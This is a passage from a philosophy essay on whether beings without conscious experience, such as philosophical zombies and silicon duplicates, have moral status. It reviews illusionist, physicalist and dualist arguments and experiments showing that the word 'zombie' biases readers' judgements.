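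To try to find out which of these beliefs "this burn is bad" more closely resembles, we can remove the mistake and see whether the judgement survives. Many physicalists are quite sure that pain is a physical process and still want an anaesthetic at the dentist's, which favours Dung's view. However, illusionists think that experience still seems non-physical to people who no longer believe it is, much as a straight stick still looks bent in water. So Kammerer could say that the illusion still influences these physicalists.

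Even so, it is hard to believe that a burn seems bad because it seems non-physical. Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, remarks that the hard problem pain poses for philosophers is not what he finds distressing about it. Dung seems to have the stronger argument about the simple claim that pain is bad.

The intuition about zombies depends on the claims that a burn is bad because of how it feels and that a state with the same causes and effects but no feeling would be much less bad. Nobody has ever attended to such a state to compare it with a felt burn. Someone with a burnt hand notices the throbbing, the wish for it to stop and her inability to think about anything else all at once, and it isn't obvious how attention alone could show her which of these makes the burn bad. Anaesthesia doesn't provide the comparison either, because along with the feeling it removes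 the patient's complaints, struggling and desire for the surgeon to stop.

Dung's defence creates a problem for the zombie verdict. If the judgement "whatever this is, this is really bad" is neutral about what "this" is, then it is also neutral about whether a zombie has it. Suppose that "this" turns out to be a pattern of brain activity. A physical duplicate with a burnt hand has the same pattern, so by the same judgement something really bad is happening to the duplicate. To exclude the zombie, we would have to add that "this" is something a physical duplicate could lack, and then the judgement would no longer be neutral about physicalism. Dung doesn't need to exclude zombies, since he is defending the moral importance of consciousness and not a verdict about duplicates. But a physicalist can't use his reply to protect the zombie verdict.

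### Frankish on what the zombie lacks

Frankish, like Kammerer, is an illusionist, but he thinks Kammerer gives too much weight to the intuitions of people who believe in irreducibly subjective experience. Frankish holds that consciousness exists and matters morally, and that people are only mistaken about what it is. Similarly, Hippocrates didn't deny that people had seizures when he said that epilepsy was not a divine affliction. Galen Strawson objects that if illusionism were true, nobody would ever have suffered or caused anyone else to suffer. Frankish gives the example of being punched on the nose. He goes into a state that he dislikes very much, and "pain" is our word for states like that, whatever they consist of.

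Frankish answers that consciousness consists of an enormous set of reactions. On his view, pain is bad because it seizes our attention, disrupts our thoughts, makes us anxious and makes us want relief. A physical duplicate would react in all the same ways. So if Frankish is right, the zombie that other philosophers describe has everything we have, including everything that matters. This is close to Levy's suggestion that functional properties ground moral status, except that Frankish calls the relevant properties consciousness. Both views are compatible with denying moral status to a machine that merely looks up the word "ouch". Frankish counts fine details of the nervous system as functional if they affect what the system does.

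Frankish also explains why the zombie's pain seems to matter less. In an earlier paper, Kammerer described a man, Piotr, who wakes every night in the worst pain imaginable, lies unable to move or speak for an hour, and remembers nothing in the morning. Piotr has a zombie twin who goes through the same functional states without feeling anything. Kammerer allowed that the twin's hour is bad too, but argued that if pain is bad because of how it feels, it would be an "amazing coincidence" if the two hours were equally bad.

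Frankish imagines Piotr's pain by recalling the worst pain he has ever had, making it worse, and adding the thought that it is irreducibly subjective. He has only a rough list of functional states, such as desires and judgements, to help him imagine the twin, so the list seems less terrible than the memory. But if illusionism is true, the pain he remembered was itself a functional state. Someone who could imagine the twin's hour in full would then be imagining the same thing Frankish imagined for Piotr, without the thought that it is irreducibly subjective.

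This is a good debunking explanation, and part of it should worry people who reject illusionism. Whatever pain is, readers of zombie stories compare a vivid memory of pain with a thin description, and they would probably care more about the remembered pain even if both creatures were suffering equally. The explanation is weaker against someone who says she has corrected for this difference. She can reply that the description is thin because it leaves out the feeling, and Frankish's answer to that assumes illusionism.

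In his other argument, Frankish removes the reactions and keeps the feeling. He supposes that Piotr is in agony, yet is relaxed, thinks pleasant thoughts, has no wish for relief and doesn't even believe that he is in pain. Frankish can't imagine this, and he certainly doesn't find it worse than having all the reactions without the feeling. Dung mentions real cases that point the same way. People with pain asymbolia recognise that they are in pain but don't seem to mind it.

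A believer in irreducible experience can reply that people with asymbolia have lost the unpleasant part of the feeling, and that distress and anxiety are feelings too, so Frankish has removed most of what hurts. She can also say that agony is bad only when the feeling and the reactions occur together. That would explain why the feeling alone seems harmless, and would mean the zombie's reactions are harmless too. So Frankish's subtraction doesn't show that reactions are enough to make pain bad, but it does cast doubt on the idea that we can tell, just by attending to a pain, that the feeling accounts for all of its badness.

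### Silicon zombies with no fact of the matter

A posteriori physicalists might hope to avoid all this, since they don't have to say that nobody feels anything. Birch (2022) argues that their view causes a different problem for ethics, one he takes from David Papineau's 2002 book on consciousness.

On this view, much of what we believe about experience is false, including that it is irreducible and that its nature is fully revealed to us. So the concept of experience can't pick out a physical property by describing it correctly. It presumably refers to whatever we are responding to when we apply it to our own states. But in humans, those states always involve at least two properties, a functional one, such as the availability of information throughout the mind, and the mechanism in the cortex that makes it available. Papineau argues that nothing about our use of the concept determines which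 of the two it refers to.

Birch illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Peter Carruthers. Someone often calls places "that sort of neighbourhood", and where she lives, the phrase fits places with both little poverty and few guns. Another country may have places with little poverty but many guns, and we could drive her round them to see whether she still uses the phrase. But nobody can experience an octopus's mental states to check whether they are "that sort" of state. If octopuses have the functional property without the cortical mechanism, there may be no fact of the matter about whether they are conscious, however much we learn about them.

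Birch combines this with his principle that conscious interests deserve higher moral priority. It follows that for many birds, fish and octopuses, there may be no fact about whether their interests deserve it. He considers four rules for deciding what to do in such cases and finds none of them comfortable.

| Rule for animals that are neither definitely conscious nor definitely non-conscious | What troubles Birch about it |
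|---|---|
| Treat them either way, but be consistent | One arbitrary choice decides how you treat a vast range of animals from then on |
| Treat them as conscious | If you can save only one animal from torture, it doesn't matter whether that animal is definitely conscious |
| Treat them as conscious, but always put definitely conscious animals first | It favours animals with brains like ours just because their brains are like ours |
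| Treat them as conscious, but give definitely conscious animals extra weight | It has the same bias, and there is no obvious way to decide how much extra weight to give |

To show what is wrong with the bias, he imagines a species of bird that evolves the ability to do moral philosophy. Like ours, the birds' concept of experience would be indeterminate between the functional property and their own neural mechanism. The birds could then put themselves ahead of us by the same reasoning that lets us put mammals first.

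The problem also affects Chalmers's silicon zombies. A silicon duplicate of Hilda would have the functional property but no cortex. If Papineau is right, she is neither definitely conscious nor definitely a zombie. An author who says she has no experience has implicitly chosen to use "experience" for the cortical mechanism. A reader who then says she doesn't matter is saying that it is all right to run someone over because she has the wrong material in her head, which hardly anyone believes.

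Papineau seems to have drawn a moral conclusion himself. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong list his forthcoming paper "Consciousness Is Not the Key to Moral Standing" among works that deny that consciousness is either necessary or sufficient for moral status.

*It probably doesn't matter whether software can be made sentient* reaches a related conclusion without claiming that there is no fact of the matter. Two physicalists, Alice and Bob, agree about what a computer system is made of and how it works, but Alice thinks it is conscious and Bob doesn't. Since neither believes in any non-physical property, they disagree only about whether our concept of experience applies to something they both know is there. One of them may well be right, but it is odd to think that whether you matter for your own sake could depend on what other people's concepts happen to refer to. It would be just as odd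 if whether the driver may kill the silicon Hilda depended on the meaning of "experience".

Dung thinks that physicalists can avoid most of the indeterminacy by accepting that our concept of experience comes with a rough functional description, much as "water" comes with a description of a clear liquid that freezes at zero degrees. The description helps determine which physical property the concept refers to. A few borderline cases would remain, but Dung argues that ethics has many of those anyway. Perhaps you ought to give ten dollars a month to charity, and you certainly needn't give a million, but there is no exact amount at which the obligation stops.

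Kammerer doubts that any such description is precise enough. He imagines meeting identical twins, Elias and Ernest, who both introduce themselves as Bob and never appear together. He firmly believes that Bob is one man, but his belief doesn't make "Bob" refer to just one of them. People's beliefs about experience also support different accounts of it. Many think that a huge population simulating a brain would not be conscious as a whole, which suggests that neurons matter. Many also think that they would stay conscious if surgeons gradually replaced their neurons with silicon chips, which suggests that only function matters.

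Dung's proposal also creates a problem for defenders of the zombie verdict. If the description we associate with experience is mainly functional, a silicon duplicate fits it and is conscious. Physicalists can still say that consciousness is what matters, but they can no longer use the silicon zombie as an example of someone who lacks it.

It isn't clear that other accounts of moral status do much better. Kammerer wants to base moral status on desires instead of experience. Desires come in many grades, from a bacterium's attraction to food to a person's lasting care for someone else. He thinks we can define desire by what it does, so any state that does the same thing counts as a desire. Dung replies that on a physicalist view anything that could ground moral status, including preferences, has borderline cases. Desires may also seem important to us partly because we feel them. Kammerer responds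 by using a concept of desire that doesn't mention feeling, but he then needs a reason to care about such desires that doesn't come from our experience of wanting things.

### Gough on letting ethics help decide who is conscious

If the physical and functional facts don't settle who is conscious, perhaps moral facts can help. In *Phenomenal consciousness and moral status*, Gough (2024) proposes that a creature's moral status partly determines whether it is conscious, instead of the other way round. He calls this "the moral option".

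Gough's main evidence comes from the dispute over whether fish feel pain. As he describes it, the two sides largely agree that an injured fish enters a state that makes it avoid further damage, changes its later behaviour and responds to painkillers. They disagree about how similar to a human a fish must be for that state to count as pain. Some researchers test whether an injured fish will accept a significant disadvantage to get a painkiller. That is a strange test if pain is just a system for avoiding damage, since getting the painkiller does nothing to prevent damage. The test makes more sense if researchers are looking for a state that is bad to be in. Gough concludes that they are already implicitly picking out the similarities that matter morally.

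Moral facts could play this role in more than one way. An object is a teapot because of its shape, size and resistance to heat, but those features count because of how people make tea. Similarly, a creature might be conscious because of entirely non-moral facts about it, while moral facts explain why those facts count. Gough prefers a version on which saying that there is something it is like to be a creature means saying that it is an appropriate object of a morally engaged kind of empathy, in which we imagine its point of view and respond to it.

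On Gough's account, an author who says that a zombie has no experience is telling readers not to empathise with it. Readers can follow that instruction, so zombies are conceivable. But a creature exactly like us would in fact deserve our empathy, so he is inclined to think that zombies are impossible. If this is right, the zombie verdict is circular in a way that readers wouldn't notice. They think the case shows them that a being without experience matters less, but the description had already ruled out empathy, one of the main ways a being comes to matter to us. Gough also thinks that some things have moral status without being conscious, such as people in comas and perhaps rainforests. So even a true report that a creature is not conscious wouldn't show that it has no moral status.

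The evidence from fish has a simpler explanation, however. Researchers may look for behaviour that involves a sacrifice because it is a sign that the fish feels bad, and feeling bad may matter morally whatever determines who feels it. The criteria would then pick out morally important features even if moral facts had no part in making anything conscious. The proposal also seems to get an ordinary explanation backwards. It is wrong to drop a live fish into hot oil because it would hurt the fish, and it is strange to add that it would hurt partly because the fish has moral status. Gough can at least deny that anglers could make fish unable to feel pain by not caring about them, since he doesn't think moral facts depend on what people believe. The point about empathy is still useful to those who find the proposal too strange, because a reader who follows the instruction to imagine no inner life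 may stop empathising before she asks whether the zombie matters.

### What a dualist can reply

Dualists reject the first premise of Kammerer's argument, and he agrees that this lets them avoid the problem it raises. They can say that experience is just as introspection presents it, and that when we attend to a burn, we are directly aware of its nature, including its badness. Birch grants that dualists don't face the problem of reference in any straightforward way either. They believe in a special property that fits our ordinary picture of experience, so the concept can refer to that property.

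The reply is consistent, but it narrows the appeal of the moral argument from the zombie verdict, which had seemed available to people with any view about physicalism. If the verdict is persuasive because of a picture of experience that only dualists and their allies accept, anyone unsure about dualism should be correspondingly less sure of the verdict.

A dualist might reply that if we are more certain that experience has a special moral importance than that physicalism is true, a conflict between them is evidence against physicalism. Brian Cutter argues this way from the indeterminacy of consciousness, and Dung reasons similarly when he suggests giving up a posteriori physicalism rather than the moral importance of consciousness. Birch cautions that it would be wishful thinking to reject a view just because it leaves us in a bleak predicament. Cutter and Dung can fairly answer that they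 are relying on a moral belief they have good reason to hold. But Kammerer argues that physicalists, at least, have much less reason to hold that belief than they suppose, so they can't settle the matter by appealing to how certain it feels.

Dualists who think that experience has no physical effects have a debunking problem of their own. If Hilda's physical duplicate in our world is a philosopher who writes that zombies don't matter, then Hilda writes the same thing in her world for the same physical reasons. Frankish adds that evolution could have made our moral instincts sensitive only to the physical features that accompany irreducibly subjective properties, not to those properties themselves. A dualist can appeal to acquaintance, as Chalmers does, or she can hold that experience does affect what we do, in which case it may help to explain why we think it matters.

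Suppose the dualist is right that attending to a burn reveals both that it is bad and that it is bad because of how it feels. She has then learned that feeling can make a state bad, but not that only feeling can. She can infer very little from her burn about whether it is bad for Hilda that her brother never gets to the clinic.

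## Experiments on the word "zombie" and what readers imagine

A reader with an accurate picture of her own experience can still misjudge philosophical zombies by imagining the wrong creature. She has probably known the word "zombie" since childhood, and it never meant an exact copy of a person. Philosophers ask readers to set the films aside, and in a 2021 paper Fischer and Sytsma tested whether people can. Everyone in their main experiment read the same story about a physical copy of a human being, but the copy was called a "zombie" for half of them and a "duplicate" for the other half. Those who read about a zombie were more willing to deny that it was conscious.

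The experiment was aimed at the argument against physicalism, so it included no question about whether the copy mattered morally. But Chalmers's trolley cases also use the word "zombie". If the word changes what readers imagine, it may also change whom they are willing to sacrifice in those cases.

### How a cancelled meaning lingers

Fischer and Sytsma blame linguistic salience bias, which is people's tendency to keep drawing inferences from a word's usual sense even when the context rules them out. Here, a sense is "salient" if people encounter it often and it covers typical examples of the thing in question.

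In *Lingering stereotypes*, Fischer and Engelhardt (2019) had already studied the bias in ordinary verbs such as "see". In a random sample of 1,000 sentences, "see" meant seeing with the eyes in 68% and something like understanding in 12%. People know that if Josh sees the issues in a dispute, it doesn't follow that the issues are physically in front of him. When 23 students rated inferences like this one, the average was 1.6 on a scale where 1 meant they were very confident that the conclusion would typically fail. Fischer and Engelhardt then measured other readers' pupils, which widen with mental effort, and found that competent speakers still make such inferences automatically.

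The proposed mechanism starts from how people normally read. A noun brings typical features to mind within about a quarter of a second, and within a second readers can usually suppress the ones that don't fit. Someone who reads about a green tomato, for example, soon stops thinking of red. Suppression is harder when a word is used in a rare sense that shares only some features with a far more common one. The reader then has to keep some of the usual features and suppress the others. But features that usually occur together reactivate one another, so the ones she keeps make the others hard to suppress.

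"Zombie" seems to be a word of this kind. To follow a philosopher, the reader has to drop the rotting flesh and the appetite for people but keep the lack of experience. Even that is difficult, because people ordinarily assume that anything with a human body and human behaviour is conscious. The philosopher's description therefore inclines the reader to think that the creature is conscious, while the word inclines her to think that it isn't. Fischer and Sytsma predicted that the word would have the stronger influence.

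### Rotting bodies and geraniums

The researchers first checked what people normally mean by "zombie". Two coders who didn't know the study's purpose classified 500 sentences from a corpus of contemporary American English and 500 made up by 50 volunteers. Among the sentences they could classify, just over 80% in each set used the word in its film sense. About 15% described someone listless or slow-witted. The philosophical sense accounted for 0.3% of the corpus sentences, compared with 2.5% for the rum cocktail.

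*Supplementary Materials for Zombie Intuitions* also reports several surveys, including one in which 79 people rated, from 1 to 7, how typical various features are of zombies. Rotting bodies averaged 6.1 and singing averaged 1.5. Feeling hungry averaged 5.4, so even the film zombie isn't a clear example of a creature without experience.

In another survey, 213 people judged how plausible it was that various beings were conscious. Zombies scored well below the midpoint. On most wordings they scored below robots and geraniums, although not all of those differences were statistically significant. Beings that "have rotting bodies and attack and eat humans" scored higher than beings called zombies. People therefore seem to associate a lack of consciousness with the word itself, not just with what film zombies do.

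### One copy under two names

In the main experiment, participants read about future scientists who scan a person's body and brain molecule by molecule and build an exact physical copy that behaves just like that person. Finally, they read that "all is dark inside" the copy. They then rated ten statements from 1 (total disagreement) to 7 (total agreement). Four were about consciousness, three attributed typical zombie features to the copy, and three attributed features that zombies typically lack.

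Fischer and Sytsma recruited people through Google advertisements for a free personality test. The 638 eligible participants were native English speakers raised in North America, at least 16 years old, with little or no training in philosophy. The analysis left out 391 who failed an attention check or got basic facts about the copy's brain or behaviour wrong. These exclusions don't explain the result, because the excluded participants showed the same effect, though it was somewhat stronger among the 247 who passed.

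Across the three clearest statements about consciousness, the average rating was 5.02 for the duplicate and 4.20 for the zombie. These averages were half a standard deviation apart (d = 0.50), which is conventionally called a medium effect. Since 4 was the neutral point, participants tended to think that the duplicate was conscious. When the copy was called a "zombie", they were close to undecided on average and didn't deny that it was conscious.

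The fourth statement was that there is something it would feel like to be the copy. The effect was about half as large, and people's answers were only weakly related to their answers to the other three. Many chose the neutral option, apparently because they didn't know what the statement meant. This is awkward for philosophers, who use almost the same phrase to explain what they mean by consciousness. The other statements may have misled people too, since two of them used the word "experience". Sytsma and Fischer found in *‘Experience’, Ordinary and Philosophical* that outside academic writing the word mostly refers to knowledge, sources of knowledge or public events.

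Fischer and Sytsma adapted Chalmers's imaginative test for positive conceivability to find out how many participants could conceive of a zombie. They counted only the 188 people who affirmed that the copy had a brain like the original's and behaved no differently. Someone in this group passed the test if they also denied that the copy was conscious.

| Statement about the copy | Rejected it for a "zombie" (93 people) | Rejected it for a "duplicate" (95 people) | One-tailed p-value |
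|---|---|---|---|
| It could have conscious experiences | 32.3% | 20.0% | 0.04 |
| It would have an inner mental life, with feelings and emotions | 39.8% | 20.0% | 0.003 |
| It would be sentient and experience its surroundings | 31.2% | 15.8% | 0.01 |
| There is something it would feel like to be it | 31.2% | 22.1% | 0.107 |

The p-values come from one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so give half the p-value of a two-tailed test. This is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction. But with a two-tailed test, the difference on the first statement would have a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The differences on the second and third statements and the overall difference in ratings would still be statistically significant.

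Fischer and Sytsma conclude that the word "zombie" accounts for up to half of the apparent conceivability of zombies, because roughly half of the denials on the second and third statements disappeared when the copy was called a "duplicate". They also conclude that most untrained people can't positively conceive of a zombie, since only 15% to 20% passed the test with the neutral word.

Because a minority can be right, Fischer and Sytsma checked whether the people who denied consciousness were better placed to judge. Neither general education nor training in science or psychology made a noticeable difference. More religious participants were slightly less likely to call the copy conscious, with a correlation of −0.23. Fischer and Sytsma had expected this, because religious people may think that souls come from God and that scientists can't make them. They conclude that the minority had no special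 insight, and that a judgement made on so little evidence deserves very little weight when most equally well-placed people disagree with it.

### Did the word just repeat the instructions?

The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Fischer & Sytsma’s “Zombie Intuitions”* carried four commentaries on the paper in September 2021. In *Comments on Fischer and Sytsma (2021)*, Chalmers finds the main result unsurprising. He argues that using the word "zombie" is like writing "non-conscious duplicate", because philosophers stipulate that a zombie isn't conscious, and even in everyday speech the word suggests that a normal mental life is missing. He counts about five reminders in the zombie version that the copy isn't conscious and only one in the other version, which he thinks explains why more people given the zombie version said that it wasn't.

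This probably explains only part of the result. Participants never saw the philosophical definition. They first read the word in quotation marks, just after the phrase "exact physical duplicate", so they had only its ordinary meaning to rely on. The word also raised their ratings of the claim that the copy would have a rotting body and would attack and eat people. It shouldn't have done so if participants took it only as a repetition of the statement that the copy wasn't conscious. Chalmers doubts that the experiment shows much influence from "rotting flesh and the like", but these ratings do show some. However, the word made no reliable difference to whether people expected slow movements and a lifeless face, which people also rated as typical of film zombies, though less so than rotting bodies.

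Chalmers also thinks that the experimenters asked the wrong question, which is a more serious problem for their second conclusion. They asked participants what the copy would be like, not whether a copy without consciousness was conceivable. If asked whether a duplicate of him would be conscious, Chalmers would answer "Yes, of course!", because in any world much like ours it would be. The experimenters would count a participant who reasoned like this as unable to conceive of zombies, even though Chalmers is their best-known defender. The link with religion fits his objection. A participant who thinks that scientists can't make souls has a view about what would really happen in the laboratory, not about what could be imagined without contradiction.

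Fischer and Sytsma didn't ask directly whether the story was contradictory or conceivable because of the results of a pilot study. In the pilot, 58 people read a similar story and rated whether it was contradictory and whether it was conceivable. People who find a story contradictory ought to find it inconceivable, but the two ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.04. About a quarter agreed with both statements or disagreed with both, and another quarter were neutral on both. Fischer and Sytsma concluded that untrained people don't understand these notions well enough to answer questions about them.

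The pilot's wording may partly explain its results. Participants had to say whether it was conceivable that such duplicates "might exist one day". Someone can find a story about a talking horse consistent without thinking that talking horses might exist one day. If participants thought the question asked for a prediction, we wouldn't expect their answers to depend on whether they found the idea of such duplicates contradictory.

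The appeal to the majority has the same weakness. The people who called the duplicate conscious may have been predicting what would happen, while some of the others may have been trying to imagine an odd possibility. If so, the two groups weren't disagreeing about conceivability, and their relative sizes are weak evidence about it.

Chalmers adds that philosophers made the same argument for years with other labels, such as Ned Block's "absent qualia" and Keith Campbell's "imitation man", and that it didn't seem notably less persuasive. But this is an impression of how philosophers reacted, and "imitation man" isn't a neutral label either, since many people would hesitate to sacrifice a man but not an imitation.

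### "All is dark inside"

In *All is Dark Inside*, Liu accepts that the word "zombie" affected people's answers but thinks this doesn't weaken the argument against physicalism, because philosophers can state it without the word. She disputes the conclusion that most participants couldn't conceive of a duplicate without experience, because the study described the lack of experience only through a metaphor.

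To understand a metaphor, readers have to work out what it is about. Nothing earlier in the story mentioned experience, and "dark" can mean sinister, gloomy or mysterious. Chalmers used the phrase in his 1996 book only after saying plainly that a zombie has no conscious experience. Liu thinks that participants who couldn't make sense of the phrase probably ignored it. They would then have been thinking about a perfect copy of an ordinary person, which they could reasonably have called conscious.

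Some of the preliminary results support her. In the survey with the geraniums, people found it fairly plausible that beings "where everything is dark inside" were conscious. Fischer and Sytsma suggest that they took the phrase to mean being full of bad thoughts and feelings. The pilot study also gives her some support. Its 58 participants read a plain statement that the duplicate lacked conscious experiences, and on average they leaned slightly towards calling such duplicates conceivable and did not lean towards calling the story contradictory. Given the trouble with the question, this is weak evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that most people can't conceive of zombies.

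The experimenters avoided saying plainly that the copy has no experience, because participants could then have ticked the matching box without imagining anything or noticing any tension with the rest of the story. This worry is reasonable, but without a plain statement, participants may not have understood the description.

Fischer and Sytsma cite Peressini's *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2014) to show that clearer wording wouldn't have helped. Peressini described the missing experience literally. He asked undergraduates whether a medical procedure could remove their inner experience without affecting their brain or behaviour, and whether a person could be physically and behaviourally identical to them but have no inner experience at all. Fischer and Sytsma report that only 8% thought the procedure was possible and only 12% thought such a person was possible.

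These figures are strikingly low, but they may not measure conceivability either. Liu points out that untrained people may not distinguish what the laws of nature allow from what is possible in the widest sense. Hardly any philosopher thinks a surgeon could really remove all of someone's experience and leave her brain as it was, so the students could have given these answers and still found zombies conceivable. An a posteriori physicalist would also have said no to both questions while granting that zombies are conceivable.

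Liu suggests telling participants that there is something strange about the copy's mind, as if "the lights are on but nobody is home". The expression usually describes someone stupid or absent-minded, but she expects readers to rule that meaning out because the copy behaves normally. This wording might work better in a study of conceivability, but it would be a poor choice for a study of moral verdicts because readers who learn that nobody is home have practically been told that the copy can't be wronged.

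### Whether "duplicate" is neutral

Frankish welcomes the finding about "zombie", but he suspects that "duplicate" also biases readers, by leading them to imagine a duplicate that has experience. If so, the low figures in the duplicate condition don't show that people lack the dualist intuition, and we can't tell how much of the gap between the two conditions comes from the word "zombie".

A related study made the limits of the copying clearer. Sytsma and Snater (2021), in *Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will*, asked 404 people from around the world to imagine an exact physical duplicate of themselves. They told participants that the scientists making it could scan only physical structure, so they couldn't copy a non-physical soul or mind if there was one. On average, participants still mildly agreed that the duplicate would be conscious (4.8 out of 7).

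This suggests that participants in the earlier experiment weren't simply assuming that the scientists had copied the soul as well. It doesn't fully answer Frankish, however, because a dualist who thinks brains produce experience by a law of nature would expect the new brain to produce experience too, even if the scientists had copied only molecules. To test his suggestion, researchers would have to ask people to imagine that such laws no longer hold.

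The fourth commentary is "How to Kill the Undeads?" by the philosopher Edouard Machery. Fischer and Sytsma cite his 2017 book on philosophical method, among other sources, for the point that many thought experiments separate features that usually go together. They expect salience bias to do the most harm in these cases. Their reply to the commentators is titled "The challenge and art of examining conceivability intuitions". The Brains Blog describes the exchange as partly about how to keep participants from reading such stories superficially. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the main experiment by late 2026, so its results still rest on a single sample.

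### Ratings of consciousness and moral verdicts

Fischer and Sytsma measured whether people thought the copy was conscious, but those judgments don't determine how people would treat it. A participant might have denied that it was conscious and still thought it wrong to destroy it.

One advantage of the word "zombie" for the moral argument is that it reminds readers that the being has no experience, so more of them judge the right case. The argument depends on judgements about such a being, but about four in five of the people who read about a "duplicate" didn't deny that it was conscious. If a researcher had asked them whether to save it, many would have been thinking of someone who could suffer, and their decision to save it would be no evidence against the consciousness requirement. Chalmers's defence of the word therefore suits ethics even better than it suits the argument against physicalism.

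Unfortunately, the word also changed other beliefs about the copy. People gave lower ratings to the statement that it would think and be intelligent, with an effect size of 0.43, close to the 0.50 for consciousness. They were also more inclined to say that it would lack free will and feel no joy. These people had all passed the checks on the copy's brain and behaviour.

This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the public's answers about "zombies" as evidence about the moral importance of experience. Levy thinks that functional properties could ground moral status, and Mogensen thinks that autonomy could. On either view, a copy that thinks badly and has no free will might matter less than a person even if experience were irrelevant. A reader who chooses to sacrifice five zombies may do so partly because she imagines them as unintelligent and dangerous.

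Frankish notes that in the popular imagination it is fine to shoot zombies and beat them with cricket bats. He also thinks the films suggest that some essence makes a body alive, and that a zombie seems to have lost it though it still moves and feeds. Hardly any biologist believes in such an essence. Frankish thinks the philosophical use of the word "zombie" encourages readers to picture consciousness in the same way, as something that could leave a person while all her mental functions kept running. A reader with that picture may feel that only a shell is left, without having asked whether it could want anything.

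Some verdicts about zombies are more susceptible to these influences than others. Chalmers's informal polls are among the most susceptible, since respondents had to supply most of the details themselves. Kriegel's zombie twin goes to the office and prepares its classes, so it is hard to confuse with a walking corpse. Philosophers may also be less susceptible because they encounter the technical sense far more often than other people do. However, Fischer and Sytsma cite unpublished work in which professional philosophers showed salience bias with other words, so expertise may not fully protect them, though that work doesn't show how "zombie" affects philosophers.

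Effects of less than a point on a seven-point scale could decide the answers of people who were already undecided, but they probably wouldn't persuade someone to kill five beings she would otherwise have thought as important as herself.

An experiment could test whether the word "zombie" affects moral judgments. Participants would read about the same being under different labels, always with a plain statement that it has no experience, and then say whether destroying it would be wrong. Researchers would also need to ask whether participants accepted that it has no experience and how intelligent they thought it was. If people with the same beliefs about the being's experience gave different moral verdicts under different labels, something else about the film monster would be affecting their judgments.

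The study by Sytsma and Snater included one moral question, about whether the physical duplicate would deserve human rights. The average answer was 5.1 out of 7. Another 482 people rated an android in which a computer perfectly simulated the person's brain, and their average was 4.5. Of the 25 statements, only two others produced a reliable difference between the duplicate and the android. People were more inclined to say that the duplicate would be alive and would feel pain when injured. Ratings for being conscious were almost equal, at 4.8 for the duplicate and 4.7 for the android.

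Sytsma and Snater argue that in ordinary speech "conscious" mostly means being awake, aware and in control, so participants who called the android conscious may not have meant that it felt anything. Their answers are therefore weak evidence that people base rights on life or pain and don't much care about consciousness. No one told participants that either being lacked experience, so we also can't tell from their answers what they would have thought a copy without it deserved.

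## Experiments on what drives judgements of moral status

A reader who tells the driver to run over a copy without experience may be reacting to its lack of feeling, but she may also doubt its intelligence or think less of copies. In 2008, the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz held that people consider what a being can experience when they ask whether it would be wrong to do something to it, but consider its beliefs, desires and intentions when they ask whether the being itself has done wrong.

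Knobe and Prinz's own experiments were about companies. Knobe explains in Scientific American's *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?* that people accepted that Acme Corporation wants to change its image, but were reluctant to say that it was getting depressed. A company seems to have wants but no feelings, which makes it a little like a zombie. But it also has no body and can't join in a conversation, so people may care less about Acme than about a person for reasons besides its apparent lack of feelings.

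For the link with morality, Knobe and Prinz drew on a survey by the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner that asked people which of two characters it would be more painful for them to harm. The answers correlated at 0.85 with how much experience people attributed to the characters, but at only 0.26 with how much agency (capacities such as planning and self-control). However, the harm people would find most painful to inflict isn't always the most wrong. Many would find it harder to kick a puppy than a rude colleague, even if kicking the colleague would be at least as wrong.

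Bryce Huebner's 2010 experiments used cases closer to philosophical zombies. He described beings that act like humans and have either a human or a robot body, and either a human brain or a computer. In one experiment, 95 people each read about one of the four combinations. They attributed beliefs to all four beings about equally, but clearly attributed pain only to the one with both a human body and a human brain. Of the 25 people who read about a human body run by a computer, 11 agreed that it felt pain and 8 disagreed.

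Huebner and Prinz also asked a moral question in a small unpublished study. Participants read about a scientist who switches off an android and erases its program without asking its permission. Some of the 89 participants read that the android could feel pain, and the others read that it had hopes, fears and other emotions. On a scale from 1 (completely permissible) to 7 (morally forbidden), the averages were 3.1 and 3.2. People leaned slightly towards permitting the scientist's action, even though they had read that the android had feelings. Perhaps they didn't believe it had feelings, or perhaps they didn't think feelings were enough to make the action wrong. A third group reading about an android with no feelings would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

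### More than one reason to care

Sytsma and Machery (2012), in *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, argue from a series of experiments that ordinary people judge moral standing by two independent cues: the capacity to feel pain and pleasure, and the complexity of a being's thinking and way of life. They suggest that this explains why some philosophers base moral standing on feeling and others on rational agency. If they are right, people should be torn about zombies, which have all of the complexity and none of the feeling. We should also expect philosophers who consult their intuitions about zombies to disagree.

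Feeling seems to be the stronger cue when people judge beings they know. Jaeger and Bosten (2026), in *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing*, studied the question in six countries. Their 2024 preprint, *Attributions of moral standing across six diverse cultures*, reports that among 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines, moral standing correlated most closely with perceived sentience in every country. But animals that seem more able to feel often also seem cleverer and more like us, and the correlation can't show how people would treat a being that was clever but felt nothing.

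In Ladak's *Features of moral consideration for artificial intelligences*, 1,163 people compared pairs of AIs that differed in eleven features. Every feature increased moral consideration, and having a human-like body was among the most influential. *Cruel nature*, a set of four studies about animals, reports that people give less moral standing to creatures with a harmful disposition, whatever they think of the creatures' intelligence or capacity to suffer. Calling something a zombie may therefore lower the moral standing people give it, because the word makes them expect an attack.

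The most direct evidence on whether people treat consciousness as a requirement for moral status comes from Hirschhorn, Negro and Mudrik's *The perceived role of consciousness in moral status attributions* (2026), which combined direct questions, moral dilemmas and ratings of many entities. According to *Minds Matter*, the website where they share the data, 1,143 people took the main survey and 350 a follow-up, some of them paid and some volunteers. Judgements of consciousness and moral status were strongly associated, but participants gave moral status to some things they didn't think were conscious and denied it to some things they did. The public therefore doesn't seem to treat consciousness as a strict requirement.

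This doesn't settle what people think about zombies, since someone may give moral status to a forest for reasons that have nothing to do with minds. Participants also fell into groups that made these decisions differently, and their backgrounds helped predict which group they belonged to. An average verdict about zombies could likewise hide one group that cares only about feeling and another that cares about plans.

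### The same behaviour with and without experience

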